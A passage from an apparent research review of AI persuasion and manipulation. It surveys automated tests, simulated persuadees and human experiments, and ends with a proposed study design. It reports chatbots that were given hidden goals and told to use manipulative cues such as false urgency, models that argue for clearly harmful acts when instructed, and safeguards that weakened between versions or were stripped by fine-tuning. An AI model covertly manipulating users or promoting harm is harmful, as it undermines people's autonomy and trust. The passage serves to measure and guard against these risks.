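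This restores direct contact only in part, because most people don't reply. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters responded and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, a campaign that targeted 100,000 voters would get 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. If the long conversations had the same effect as the open conversation in Kalla's experiment, 21 percentage points, they would win over 36 to 71 people. With the 2.1-point effect on votes that Lin and colleagues found for Harris, they would gain 4 to 7 votes. Some people who reply presumably support the campaign already, which would reduce these numbers, though shorter exchanges might add a few.

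Low interest extends beyond text messages. 虎嗅's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, mentions that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI. Contact may also harm the sender. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, report that people in the United States and the United Kingdom penalise campaign outreach both for trying to persuade them and for using AI.

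Tadepalli goes further and argues that there is no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world, because the studies test "easy-mode persuasion" on people who have volunteered their attention. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the midterms, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it. If the ads had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Covert foreign operations have also done badly. OpenAI's first report covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

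This is good evidence against very large effects but weak evidence about small ones. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and polls that miss by four points can't reveal an effect of half a point. An advertisement made with AI is also a one-way message, so its failure doesn't show that a conversation would fail. The foreign operations never found an audience, so it is unknown how their messages would have affected one. OpenAI can also report only the operations it detects, which may well be the clumsier ones.

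Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI can change minds but expects several bottlenecks to limit its influence. Getting people's attention is difficult, and shifting a view they already hold is harder still. Attention is a serious obstacle for a campaign or a foreign government, which has to find an audience first, but much less of one for a company whose chatbot millions of people already consult every day. Kalla's experiment imitates such a company, and its result is reassuring for a policy that comes up only when users happen to mention it. Repeating the experiment with a subject people ask chatbots about every week, such as diet or pensions, would show whether the covert effect stays small.

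## Automated tests that use models as judges and as simulated people

Kalla's experiment needed 3,160 people and eight weeks. A developer can't repeat that for every new model, but can run automated tests in which language models replace some or all of the people.

### Three ways to score a persuader

In the simplest design, the tested model writes a persuasive text and another model grades it. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) had models explain why one of two arguments was better suited to a speech. A judge, GPT-4o, compared each explanation with one that GPT-4 had written earlier. They showed it each pair in both orders, because judges can favour a text for its position. The judge agreed with 77% of 211 human verdicts. However, a text that seems persuasive doesn't necessarily persuade. *Sensed but Not Told* cites experiments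 in which a chatbot's emotional language or personality changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations.

In the second design, a simulated persuadee rates its agreement with a claim, talks with the tested model and rates the claim again. Some researchers then divide the change by the largest change possible in that direction. When agreement rises on a five-point scale, the formula is

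score = (after − before) / (5 − before)

A simulated person who moves from 2 to 4 scores 0.67, while one who moves from 4 to 5 scores 1 despite moving half as far. Other tests measure actions instead of ratings. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist and is scored on how much of $100 the simulated target hands over.

In the third design, a judge records only whether the model tried to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeded.

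### The Attempt to Persuade Eval

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, built the Attempt to Persuade Eval to measure such attempts. It has 600 topics in six equal categories, which range from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and clearly harmful acts such as physical violence. Each test has four steps:

1. GPT-4o plays a person who barely believes a claim (0 to 20 on a scale from 0 to 100) and explains why.
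2. The tested model, which has instructions to persuade this person, replies.
3. One model checks whether the reply is a refusal, and another classifies it as an attempt to persuade or not.
4. The conversation continues for three rounds, and the models classify each reply.

GPT-4o tried to persuade on 59 of the 100 clearly harmful topics. When the researchers asked it directly to help with the same acts, it refused every time, so its safeguards against assisting with harm didn't reliably stop it from promoting harm.

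Three researchers labelled a sample of replies by hand, and the judge matched their majority verdict 84% of the time. That is decent, since the sample left out outright refusals, which are easy to label, and included extra replies of the rarer kind. But the judge couldn't grade how hard a model was trying. Its accuracy fell from 86% on the coarsest scale to 2% on a scale with 100 levels, where guessing would be right 1% of the time.

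*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) reported results for newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on fewer than 10% of the clearly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro attempted it on nearly all of them, compared with 35% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 90% with a low reasoning setting and about 25% with a high one. All three companies have since released newer models, but the results show that such a test can detect a safeguard that has weakened between versions.

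The test measures whether a model obeys an instruction to persuade. It doesn't show how often a model persuades people without being told to. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) argues that earlier research has overlooked this kind of persuasion.

### Nine tests of the same fifteen models

If persuasiveness is a single ability, different tests should rank models in a similar order. Dementaviciute and colleagues checked this by adapting nine published tests and running them all on the same fifteen models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. Every test that needed a simulated persuadee used GPT-4.1 mini, and every one that needed a judge used GPT-4o, which should have made the results more alike.

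Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. One test gave unstable results. Among the other eight, the average rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.25. Correcting for random noise raised it only to 0.29, so noise explains little of the disagreement.

If scores are roughly normally distributed, two tests with a correlation of 0.25 agree about 58% of the time on which of two models is more persuasive, compared with 50% by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the average correlation runs from 0.00 to 0.50, or from 50% to 67% agreement. Among the five most capable models, the average correlation was 0.00. So a company that finds its new model less persuasive than a leading rival on one test has learned almost nothing about how the two would compare on another.

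Combining tests might help. If they all measure the same ability imperfectly, and the average correlation between two of them is r, the reliability of an average of k tests is

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.25, a developer would need 12 tests to reach 0.8, a common standard. No number of tests would be enough if r is 0, as it is among the most capable models.

### Refusals and manipulation tasks

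Some of the disagreement comes from refusals. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero, the same as an attempt that convinces nobody. When they left out refusals and empty replies, the average correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34.

That correction covers only open refusals. In one test, models had to write a paragraph supporting a false answer to a factual question. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false answer instead of defending it. When it defended the answer, the simulated reader accepted it 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. The 91% may slightly overstate its persuasiveness, because the model may have complied more often when the false answer was easy to defend. Still, its low score on this test came mostly from correcting false answers rather than from failing to persuade the reader when it defended them.

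The kind of task also seems to matter. Five of the eight tests involve mostly rational persuasion, such as arguing for a position on a social issue, and their rankings had an average correlation of 0.56 with each other. The other three involve manipulation: defending false answers, playing a con artist, and getting someone to say a codeword without noticing. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.03 with each other and 0.06 with those from the first five. This pattern is only suggestive, because the researchers tried 18 ways of grouping the eight tests and none gave a statistically significant result after correction.

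The rational tests may also agree partly because generally capable models do well on all of them. Their rankings correlated with a measure of general capability at 0.50 to 0.90. For example, the test on social issues correlated at 0.56 with a test of persuading someone to eat less meat, but this fell to −0.01 after the researchers adjusted for capability.

A regulator can't tell from a low manipulation score whether the model lacks the ability to manipulate people or refuses to. The difference matters because safeguards can fail. Across the clearly harmful categories, GPT-4o attempted persuasion on 48% to 91% of topics before Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned it to remove its safeguards, and on 93% to 100% afterward. Developers can measure ability separately by testing a model before its final safety training.

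### Whether simulated people respond as people do

Dementaviciute and colleagues reran two of the tests with a Claude model playing the person being persuaded and got fairly similar rankings, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.83. But agreement between two simulated people doesn't show that either responds as a real person would.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared models with users of ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that change it. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, one that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They also agreed with each other considerably more than with the real posters.

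The models made different kinds of mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 75% of the replies that hadn't changed the poster's view, while GLM-4.7 accepted about 27%. The same persuader could therefore look dangerous against one simulated person and harmless against another. Some of these apparent errors may come from the data, since posters may not have read or acknowledged every reply. But the models also favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas people were more likely to change their view when a reply brought in new content.

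Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (July 2026) reported a more controlled comparison in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their opinions on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments. Half of the participants saw a negated version of the statement about each topic. Six models then simulated each participant, using the person's starting opinion, demographic details and personality scores.

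The wording affected people's starting opinions on two of the topics, but had no significant effect on how much they changed their minds. It did affect how much the simulated people changed theirs in three of the six models. On a five-point scale, people's support for basic income fell by 0.43 points with one wording and 0.36 with the other. When Gemini 3 Flash simulated the same people, support fell by 0.54 and 0.05.

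The gap between wordings was 0.07 points for people and 0.49 for Gemini. If people's changes had a standard deviation of about 1 point, the true human gap is unlikely to be much above 0.3, which suggests that wording affected Gemini more. A significant effect in Gemini and a non-significant one in people wouldn't show this on their own, because the human experiment could have missed a small effect.

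A simulation can also get the average right and still be wrong about individuals. The average final opinion in GPT-5 Mini's simulation was within about 0.01 points of the human average, but the model's typical error for a single person was 0.82 points. All six models failed when they also had to guess people's starting opinions.

Describing simulated people in more detail may not solve this. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) proposes personalised simulation as a better way to test persuasion. But in the experiment by Pohl and colleagues, removing the demographic and personality details made no consistent difference to accuracy.

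### Models that know the textbook result

Language models are trained on text that describes the classic experiments, so a simulated person may produce the expected result because the model recognises the experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, September 2026) tested this by giving the disease problem to gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. When the prompt presented the problem as a routine task, the model nearly always chose the certain option, and the gap between the two wordings was 2 percentage points. When the prompt named the framing experiment, the model chose the certain option 99% of the time under the gain wording and 38% under the loss wording, a gap of 62 points.

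The gap was even larger (79 points) in a new scenario with invented content, so the model wasn't just repeating the published figures. It may have learned what a framing experiment is supposed to show and produced that result. Bose used only one model and one scenario of each kind. The experiments on chatbot advice also showed that other models respond to wording without any such hint. But the result means a simulated framing effect could depend on a single sentence in the instructions.

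Pilli and Nallur had models predict the choices of the people who had talked with their chatbot, given each person's demographic details and the conversation up to the choice. GPT-4.1 predicted 76% of choices correctly in the investment problem, 63% in the travel problem and 60% in the tunnel problem, but only 48% in the restaurant problem. Including the conversation helped in two of the six problems, investments and travel, where accuracy without it was 62% and 47%. Replacing the participants' replies with random text hardly changed the accuracy, so the models were apparently relying on the structure of the conversation and not on what people had said.

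The simulated framing effects were much larger than those in people. After the simple conversation, GPT-4.1's framing effect on the tunnel problem had an h of 1.77, compared with 0.205 for people. If choices were split evenly overall, about 89% of simulated people would choose an option under one frame and 11% under the other, compared with 55% and 45% of real people. Telling the model to act like a human who is highly susceptible to biases reduced its effect on this problem to 0.69, but produced a status quo bias of 2.77 in the investment problem, where people had shown almost none (0.08). Newer models weren't necessarily better at reproducing whether a bias appeared. GPT-4.1 matched people in 9 of 12 cases, and GPT-5 in 4.

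### Detecting manipulation and predicting its effect

Model judges might do better when given real people's conversations. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) presents PUPPET, a dataset of such conversations from 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each person asked GPT-4o an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. In some conditions, the model had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial, and was instructed to use manipulative tactics. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

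The researchers then applied existing methods for detecting manipulation to the transcripts. Eight of the nine resulting scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with how much people's beliefs had changed. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14.

The detectors can still be useful. A salesman who lies to a customer has tried to deceive her even if she doesn't believe him, and a detector may be right to flag the lie. But a detector's score can't replace a measurement of the effect on people, and a conversation that no detector flags may still change someone's mind.

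Shen and colleagues also asked four models to predict each person's final rating from the transcript and their starting rating. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46. These correlations are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem, because both changes were calculated by subtracting the same starting rating. A model that predicted a final rating of 50 for everyone would probably also get a positive correlation, since people who start with extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle. The models' typical errors were 20 to 22 points. Predicting the average change for everyone would give an error of about 22 points, so the transcript added little accuracy.

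*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o as both the simulated person and the judge. Thirteen models each had 1,000 four-turn conversations with GPT-4o, which played a user with a problem such as a difficult purchase. As the judge, GPT-4o scored the tested model from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies. Four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged more than 30 out of a possible 150.

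The total manipulation score had a correlation of −0.89 with the simulated user's resistance, but this may not mean that manipulation works, because the same model played the user and judged the conversation. It could have linked manipulation with giving in in both roles. The correlation also came from 65 averages, one for each model in each of five kinds of scenario, and averages hide most of the variation between conversations. In PUPPET, where the users were people, detector scores were almost unrelated to belief change. Scoring from 0 to 10 also requires fine distinctions, which the judge in the Attempt to Persuade Eval made poorly.

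### What simulated people can't show about the four findings

A model that plays the person being persuaded can show a framing effect, but the size of that effect is weak evidence of its size in people. It can be close to zero or several times the effect in people, depending on the model and the prompt.

Simulated people can also give misleading results in tests of agenda-setting. Suppose a chatbot tells a simulated voter that the main issues in an election are housing, health and crime. When researchers then ask the voter which issues matter most, the chatbot's list is still in the model's input, so the model may simply repeat it. A real person would have to remember the list and care about it.

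The sleeper effect depends on people forgetting over several weeks, which a simulated persuadee doesn't do. Researchers could delete the warning from the model's input and keep the arguments, but that would assume that people forget the warning first, which is what the experiment is meant to test. They could also tell the model that six weeks have passed, but a model trained on text about the sleeper effect might then imitate it.

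Simulations can make an inoculation treatment look far more effective than it is, as happened with the misinformation briefing that Guo and colleagues tested. A developer who chose a warning based on such a simulation might find that it protected hardly anyone.

### What automated tests can measure

The best argument for automated tests is that some questions are too dangerous to study with people. Nobody can ethically run an experiment on whether a chatbot can talk people into terrorism. Automated tests are also cheap and easy to repeat. Kowal and colleagues report that their test takes about ten minutes for a model they access online, so a developer could run it on every version before release and try many prompts.

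Automated tests have these advantages when they measure what a model writes. They can measure how often a model refuses, how often it attempts persuasion and which tactics it uses, if the judge agrees well enough with human readers. They can also count which issues a model raises, or check whether its advice changes when a user rewords the same facts. CogManip's most useful results are of this kind. In 13,000 conversations, the judge never found a model flatly denying facts or doubling down on a falsehood, while flattery was among the most common tactics.

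Even these results depend somewhat on the simulated person. In the Attempt to Persuade Eval, GPT-4o refused 28% of the clearly harmful topics when another copy of GPT-4o played the person, and 19% when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. To account for this, researchers can use several simulated people and report the range of results.

Automated tests can't yet measure how many people would change their minds. Researchers can check a simulated result on a harmless topic by running the same experiment with people, but they can't do this for the most dangerous topics, so nobody can verify a simulated success rate there. The attempt rate is a better basis for safeguards because human readers can check whether a message is meant to recruit someone, and nobody has to be exposed to it as a target.

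## Tests with human participants and what they leave out

Google DeepMind, researchers at Yale and Shanghai AI Lab have run experiments with people to judge the risks from particular models. These experiments measure changes in opinion on a subject the researchers choose, usually within minutes of the conversation.

### The Google DeepMind manipulation study

Akbulut and colleagues tested 10,101 people in nine experiments, one for each combination of three topics (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India). They measured separately how often Gemini 3 Pro tried to manipulate people and how much it changed them.

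Participants began by giving an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, they divided a hypothetical sum between a safer fund and a riskier one, and in the health experiments they chose between two invented supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

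- **Cards.** Participants read information cards that favoured one side.
- **Hidden goal.** Participants talked with a chatbot that secretly argued for one side. It had instructions not to deceive them or invent information.
- **Hidden goal and manipulation.** Participants talked with a chatbot that also had instructions to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it. For example, they could sign a petition, donate part of their bonus to a campaign group or invest it in their chosen funds. Participants learned only at the end that the groups and funds were fictitious.

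A language model then looked for eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot with instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the other chatbot. Each conversation had at least five rounds, so the other chatbot's users probably had a higher than 8.8% chance of seeing a cue at some point. If cues occurred independently, the chance over five replies would be 37%, but cues probably cluster in some conversations, which would lower that figure.

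The researchers measured belief change according to participants' starting opinions. They counted whether those who disagreed with the message switched sides, and whether the rest strengthened their view by moving at least halfway to the end of the scale.

| Subject and outcome | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy, strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
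| Finance, switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance, strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health, switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health, strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |

On policy questions, the chatbot told to manipulate used manipulative cues in more than three times as many replies as the one that wasn't, but it persuaded only slightly more people to switch sides. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model manipulates doesn't consistently predict how much it influences people.

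The evidence for this conclusion is narrow, however. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, where a simple 95% interval for the difference in switching runs from about −3 to 9 percentage points. In the health conversations, the instructions to manipulate raised the share who switched sides from 41% to 55%, far more than chance would be likely to produce.

Individual cues had mixed associations with belief change. People changed their beliefs less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more in conversations that maligned other groups or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations don't show what effect the cues had. For example, a chatbot may appeal to fear because the participant is already resisting. The judge was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones, and its errors would hide some real associations.

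Actions changed less than opinions. About 40% of people who talked with the manipulative chatbot signed a petition for its side, compared with 34% of those who read the cards. In finance, 62% invested their bonus after talking with the manipulative chatbot, compared with 52% after reading the cards. Neither chatbot significantly changed what people did in the health experiments.

### Why finance looks most dangerous

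Akbulut and colleagues describe AI manipulation as most effective in finance and least effective in health, based on odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who didn't. In finance, 316 people strengthened their view after talking with the manipulative chatbot and 328 did not, so the odds were 0.96. After reading the cards, 99 did and 489 did not, so the odds were 0.20. Dividing the chatbot odds by the card odds, before rounding, gives an odds ratio of 4.76. The ratio was 1.46 for policy and 1.04 for health.

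But the share of people who strengthened their view after talking with this chatbot was lowest in finance (49%) and highest in health (59%). Finance has the largest odds ratio because so few people strengthened their view after reading the cards. People may be reluctant to put nearly all their money into one fund, which would make the chatbot's result harder to achieve, or the finance cards may have been unconvincing. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the cards could explain part of the pattern. Measuring how much would have required another group that read nothing slanted.

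The comparison between countries has a similar problem. Participants in India changed their minds and took action at different rates from those in the other two countries. This doesn't show that AI affected them differently, because the researchers combined the chatbot groups with the group that read cards, and the policies varied by country.

### Seven models and a campaign video

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 people. The conversations were about two American proposals, a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour and in-state college tuition for immigrants without legal status.

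In the first experiment, in August 2025, chatbots raised the share of people who supported the tuition proposal by 20.3 percentage points. A campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds raised it by 13.5. Chen and Kalla's earlier research had found little difference between chatbots and campaign material, so newer models seem to have become more persuasive than campaign material. But the chatbot conversations took longer than the video. The chatbots typically wrote 614 words, which takes two or three minutes to read, and participants also had to write replies.

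On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers used the result for a video from their earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. The adjustment reduced the video's effect from 9.7 points to 5.9, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The chatbots had the larger effect either way, but the adjustment increased their lead from 3.9 points to 7.7.

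In the second experiment, in November 2025, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the most minds (18.7 points), followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). Claude's lead over Grok is fairly reliable, because Claude models beat Grok 4 on both issues in both experiments. The order of the two models in between could easily be due to chance. All four companies have since released newer models.

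The researchers also tested the information prompt, which had been the most persuasive in the *Levers* experiments. Averaged across models, it was no better than a plain instruction to persuade. It reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7 and GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Chen, Kalla and Le report that it made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but chance could easily explain those gains. The largest was 3.3 points, with a standard error of about 4.6.

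The choice of prompt can hide much of a model's ability in a safety test. A developer that tested GPT-5 only with the information prompt would have measured about half the effect it had with a simpler prompt.

GPT-5 with the plain prompt often urged people to take action, such as calling their representative. Another model rated 4,790 of the conversations, and in those ratings calls to action were associated with larger changes in attitude, while named sources and statistics were not. But the calls to action may partly result from persuasion, since a chatbot may be more likely to suggest signing a petition once the user has begun to agree.

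### The Shanghai AI Lab risk report

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Shanghai AI Lab, summarises an earlier experiment by the lab and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. Models tried to change human participants' opinions on nine controversial topics. More capable models were more persuasive, while weaker persuaders often reinforced the view they were arguing against. The summary doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effects, so it adds little to the evidence from the larger studies.

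In the report's new tests, models try to persuade other models. Ten models tried to reverse another model's attitude, and any movement in the intended direction counted as a success. Their success rates ranged from 82% to 99%, compared with 65% to 94% when the same ten tried to manipulate votes. The two sets of rates had a rank correlation of only about 0.1, and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 came last in the attitude test and first in the voting test. Grok 4 did slightly better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 at manipulating votes, although it was clearly less persuasive with people in the experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le.

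Liu and colleagues also trained models to resist persuasion, which reduced the average change in one small model's opinions by 62%. Such training could protect AI agents from other AI systems, but it wouldn't protect a person who talks with a persuasive chatbot.

### What Google and the European Union ask for

Manipulation is one of the risks Google assesses before releasing a new frontier model. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for manipulation, a level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm without extra safeguards. The company's definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts.

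Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind (2026) said it bases its tests of models for manipulation on the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, but still described the capability level as exploratory.

Under its current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google sets alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026, it also added lower levels for risks that are significant but less than severe. These cover weapons, AI research and misaligned models, but not manipulation, so the framework has no intermediate category for a model that is worryingly manipulative but still below the critical level.

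Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also mention manipulation or related concepts in public documents about their models. Such a mention doesn't necessarily mean that the company has run an experiment with people.

The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes harmful manipulation among the systemic risks developers should assess. Akbulut and colleagues point out that both documents define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes.

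No ethical experiment can measure those outcomes directly, because researchers can't deliberately cause participants significant harm, so Akbulut and colleagues used invented funds and bonuses of a few dollars. They argue that developers should also measure manipulative behaviour, which is visible before release and which they consider harmful even when it fails. But their policy results suggest that developers can't use manipulative behaviour to predict outcomes, so a regulator who wants to know about both needs to have both measured.

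### Six features that most tests lack

Older research on persuasion suggests six features that would make these tests more informative. In the table, "not reported" means the main text doesn't mention the feature. The entries for Shanghai come from the short summary by Liu and colleagues, and the original experiment may have covered more. The last column gives a study with an AI speaker that covers the feature.

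| Feature | Google DeepMind study | Seven-model comparison | Shanghai experiment | Covered elsewhere by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing varied with the facts held constant | No | No | Not reported | Pilli and Nallur, for gain and loss wording |
| Importance of issues measured | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Apparently no one |
| Delayed measurement | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Hackenburg and colleagues |
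| Group with a warning or disclosure | No | No | Not reported | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
| Users' idea of the source measured | Yes, after the conversation | Not reported | Not reported | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, in part |
| Users able to avoid the topic | No | No | Not reported | Kalla |

The two large studies varied the chatbots' prompts, but neither comparison isolates framing. Telling a chatbot to manipulate people changes both its tactics and its claims, and the information prompt changes how many facts it gives. In the Google DeepMind study's health experiments, participants could choose to discuss sleep, digestion or inflammation, but they still had to discuss the supplements.

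That study usefully asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the chatbot's main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves. In the policy experiments, the average was 3.64 for the chatbot with only a hidden goal and 3.50 for the one that also had instructions to manipulate. In finance, the averages were 3.80 and 3.82. So people tended to think that a chatbot with a hidden goal was on their side, and the instructions to manipulate barely changed this. But because people gave these ratings after the conversation, it is unclear whether trusting the chatbot made them easier to persuade or agreeing with it led them to trust it.

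### The charge that the field repeats an old mistake

Wardle and colleagues argue that gaps like these come from an outdated picture of persuasion, the stimulus-response model, in which a message is a stimulus that changes the attitude of each person who receives it. Communication scholars have criticised this model for decades because people interpret messages differently depending on who they think is speaking and why. Wardle and colleagues argue that experiments on AI persuasion revive the model by treating the chatbot as the same stimulus for everyone. They are writing about chatbots that correct false beliefs, but the criticism applies equally to tests of risk.

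They identify four things that such experiments rarely measure:

- **Mental models** are users' ideas of what a system knows, how it produces answers and whose interests it serves.
- **Anthropomorphism** means attributing human qualities to the system. These can be unflattering, as when a participant complained that the chatbot saw everything as "sunshine and rainbows".
- **Folk theories** are informal explanations of how AI works, such as the belief that liberals program all chatbots.
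- **Epistemic literacy** is the ability to judge where a claim comes from, how reliable it is and when to check it.

Wardle and colleagues also question what the treatment is when a chatbot adapts to each participant. In the 2024 conspiracy experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, a single short prompt produced about 1.4 million words of conversation. The chatbot often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that relies on open questions, affirmation and reflective listening, although the prompt didn't mention this method. Wardle and colleagues conclude that a randomised trial can't control the intervention, which is its central variable.

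That conclusion goes too far, because random assignment requires only that chance decides who talks with the chatbot, not that everyone receives the same words. Psychotherapy trials also use random assignment, though no two sessions are alike. Such a trial measures the average effect of a particular model with a particular prompt, which is what a developer needs to know before releasing it. The average doesn't show which part of the conversation made the difference. To study that, other researchers need the prompts, model versions and transcripts, and Wardle and colleagues are right to ask for them.

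Their criticism is stronger when someone applies an average to a new population. Suppose half of users see a chatbot as an expert and move by 16 points, while the other half see it as biased and don't move at all. A trial would correctly find an average effect of 8 points. In a country where 80% of users see it as an expert, the average would be 12.8 points, but researchers could predict this only if they had measured how people saw the chatbot.

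Some experiments have begun to collect this information. Fan and colleagues found that most of their measures of how participants perceived the chatbots were associated with whether participants were persuaded. People who had taken the AI literacy tutorial tended to rate the chatbots as more persuasive than the control group did (5.21 against 4.85, p = 0.052), although the chatbots persuaded fewer of them. If that difference is real, people can recognise that a chatbot is persuasive without being persuaded by it.

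Asking participants before the conversation whether the chatbot might be biased would make cause and effect easier to separate, but the question itself could make them more wary. Researchers could ask only a random half of participants beforehand and check whether the question changes the result.

### Which omissions matter for which purpose

A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know how persuasive it could be under favourable conditions. Keeping people in the conversation and measuring their attitudes immediately suits this purpose, because both choices usually make the effect larger. Google's framework similarly calls for capability tests in general to give models appropriate tools and computing power, so that the results reflect what other people could build with the models.

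However, the result isn't a true upper bound on influence. Akbulut and colleagues note that they could instruct the model to be more adversarial with simulated participants than was acceptable with real ones. The results for GPT-5 show that a poorly chosen prompt can hide much of a model's ability. A single conversation also can't show whether influence builds over months of use. Kalla's eight-week experiment found little sign of this, but it covered only one kind of policy.

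Leaving out issue importance is a more serious problem for this purpose, because no amount of prompting can reveal an outcome that nobody measures.

Someone forecasting a model's effect on an election has more reason to worry that the effect will fade and that users will avoid the subject. After the contest with expert human persuaders, the AI's effect shrank nearly sevenfold over several months, so a forecast based on the immediate result would be far too high even if every voter had the conversation. Kalla's experiment suggests a further large reduction when users don't have to discuss the subject.

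A regulator comparing two models can largely ignore what users believed about AI beforehand, because random assignment gives each model a similar mix of trusting and suspicious users. It should care more about whether each model had a prompt that suited it. A company launching a chatbot in a new country does need to consider prior beliefs, because those of its users there may be very different from those of the people in the trial.

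The most useful addition for choosing safeguards would be a group that is told the chatbot's goal. A test can now show that a chatbot is persuasive without showing whether this disclosure would help. Adding a fourth group of the same size to the Google DeepMind design would require about a third more participants.

None of the three experiments can show how much of a model's influence comes from which true facts it stresses. Measuring that requires holding the facts constant, which matters when a developer is considering a fact-checker as a safeguard.

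## A test of AI influence that measures all four effects

Separate studies have already tried most of the features that current tests leave out. A single experiment could combine them by randomly assigning people to five groups:

- **No conversation.** Participants only answer questions.
- **Balanced.** Participants talk with a chatbot that gives both sides of a policy equal space.
- **One-sided.** The chatbot stresses one side, using only true statements.
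- **Disclosed before.** A notice reveals the one-sided chatbot's goal before the conversation.
- **Disclosed after.** The same notice appears after the conversation.

The researchers should prepare about ten policies and give each participant one of them, so that the result doesn't depend on a single topic.

### One participant's path

Suppose a woman in the one-sided group is assigned the airport runway policy. She rates her support for it from 0 to 100 and ranks ten issues, one for each policy, by importance. The researchers don't yet ask her about jobs or noise, because that would remind her of the points the chatbot will leave out.

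She then talks with the chatbot for about ten minutes. The researchers have checked 40 facts about the runway, half of them favourable. The balanced chatbot uses ten from each side, while the one-sided chatbot uses 20 unfavourable ones. Both have to use the same number of facts because the number of claims matters so much to persuasion. In their contest between AI and expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 conditions.

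Models don't keep to such quotas exactly. Hackenburg and colleagues had this problem with message length and solved it by resetting the target every day. If the intended average is E, and the model has averaged M over a share p of the sample, the target for the rest is

(E − p × M) / (1 − p)

A chatbot that has averaged 23 facts over the first 40% of conversations would get a new target of (20 − 0.4 × 23) / 0.6, or 18.

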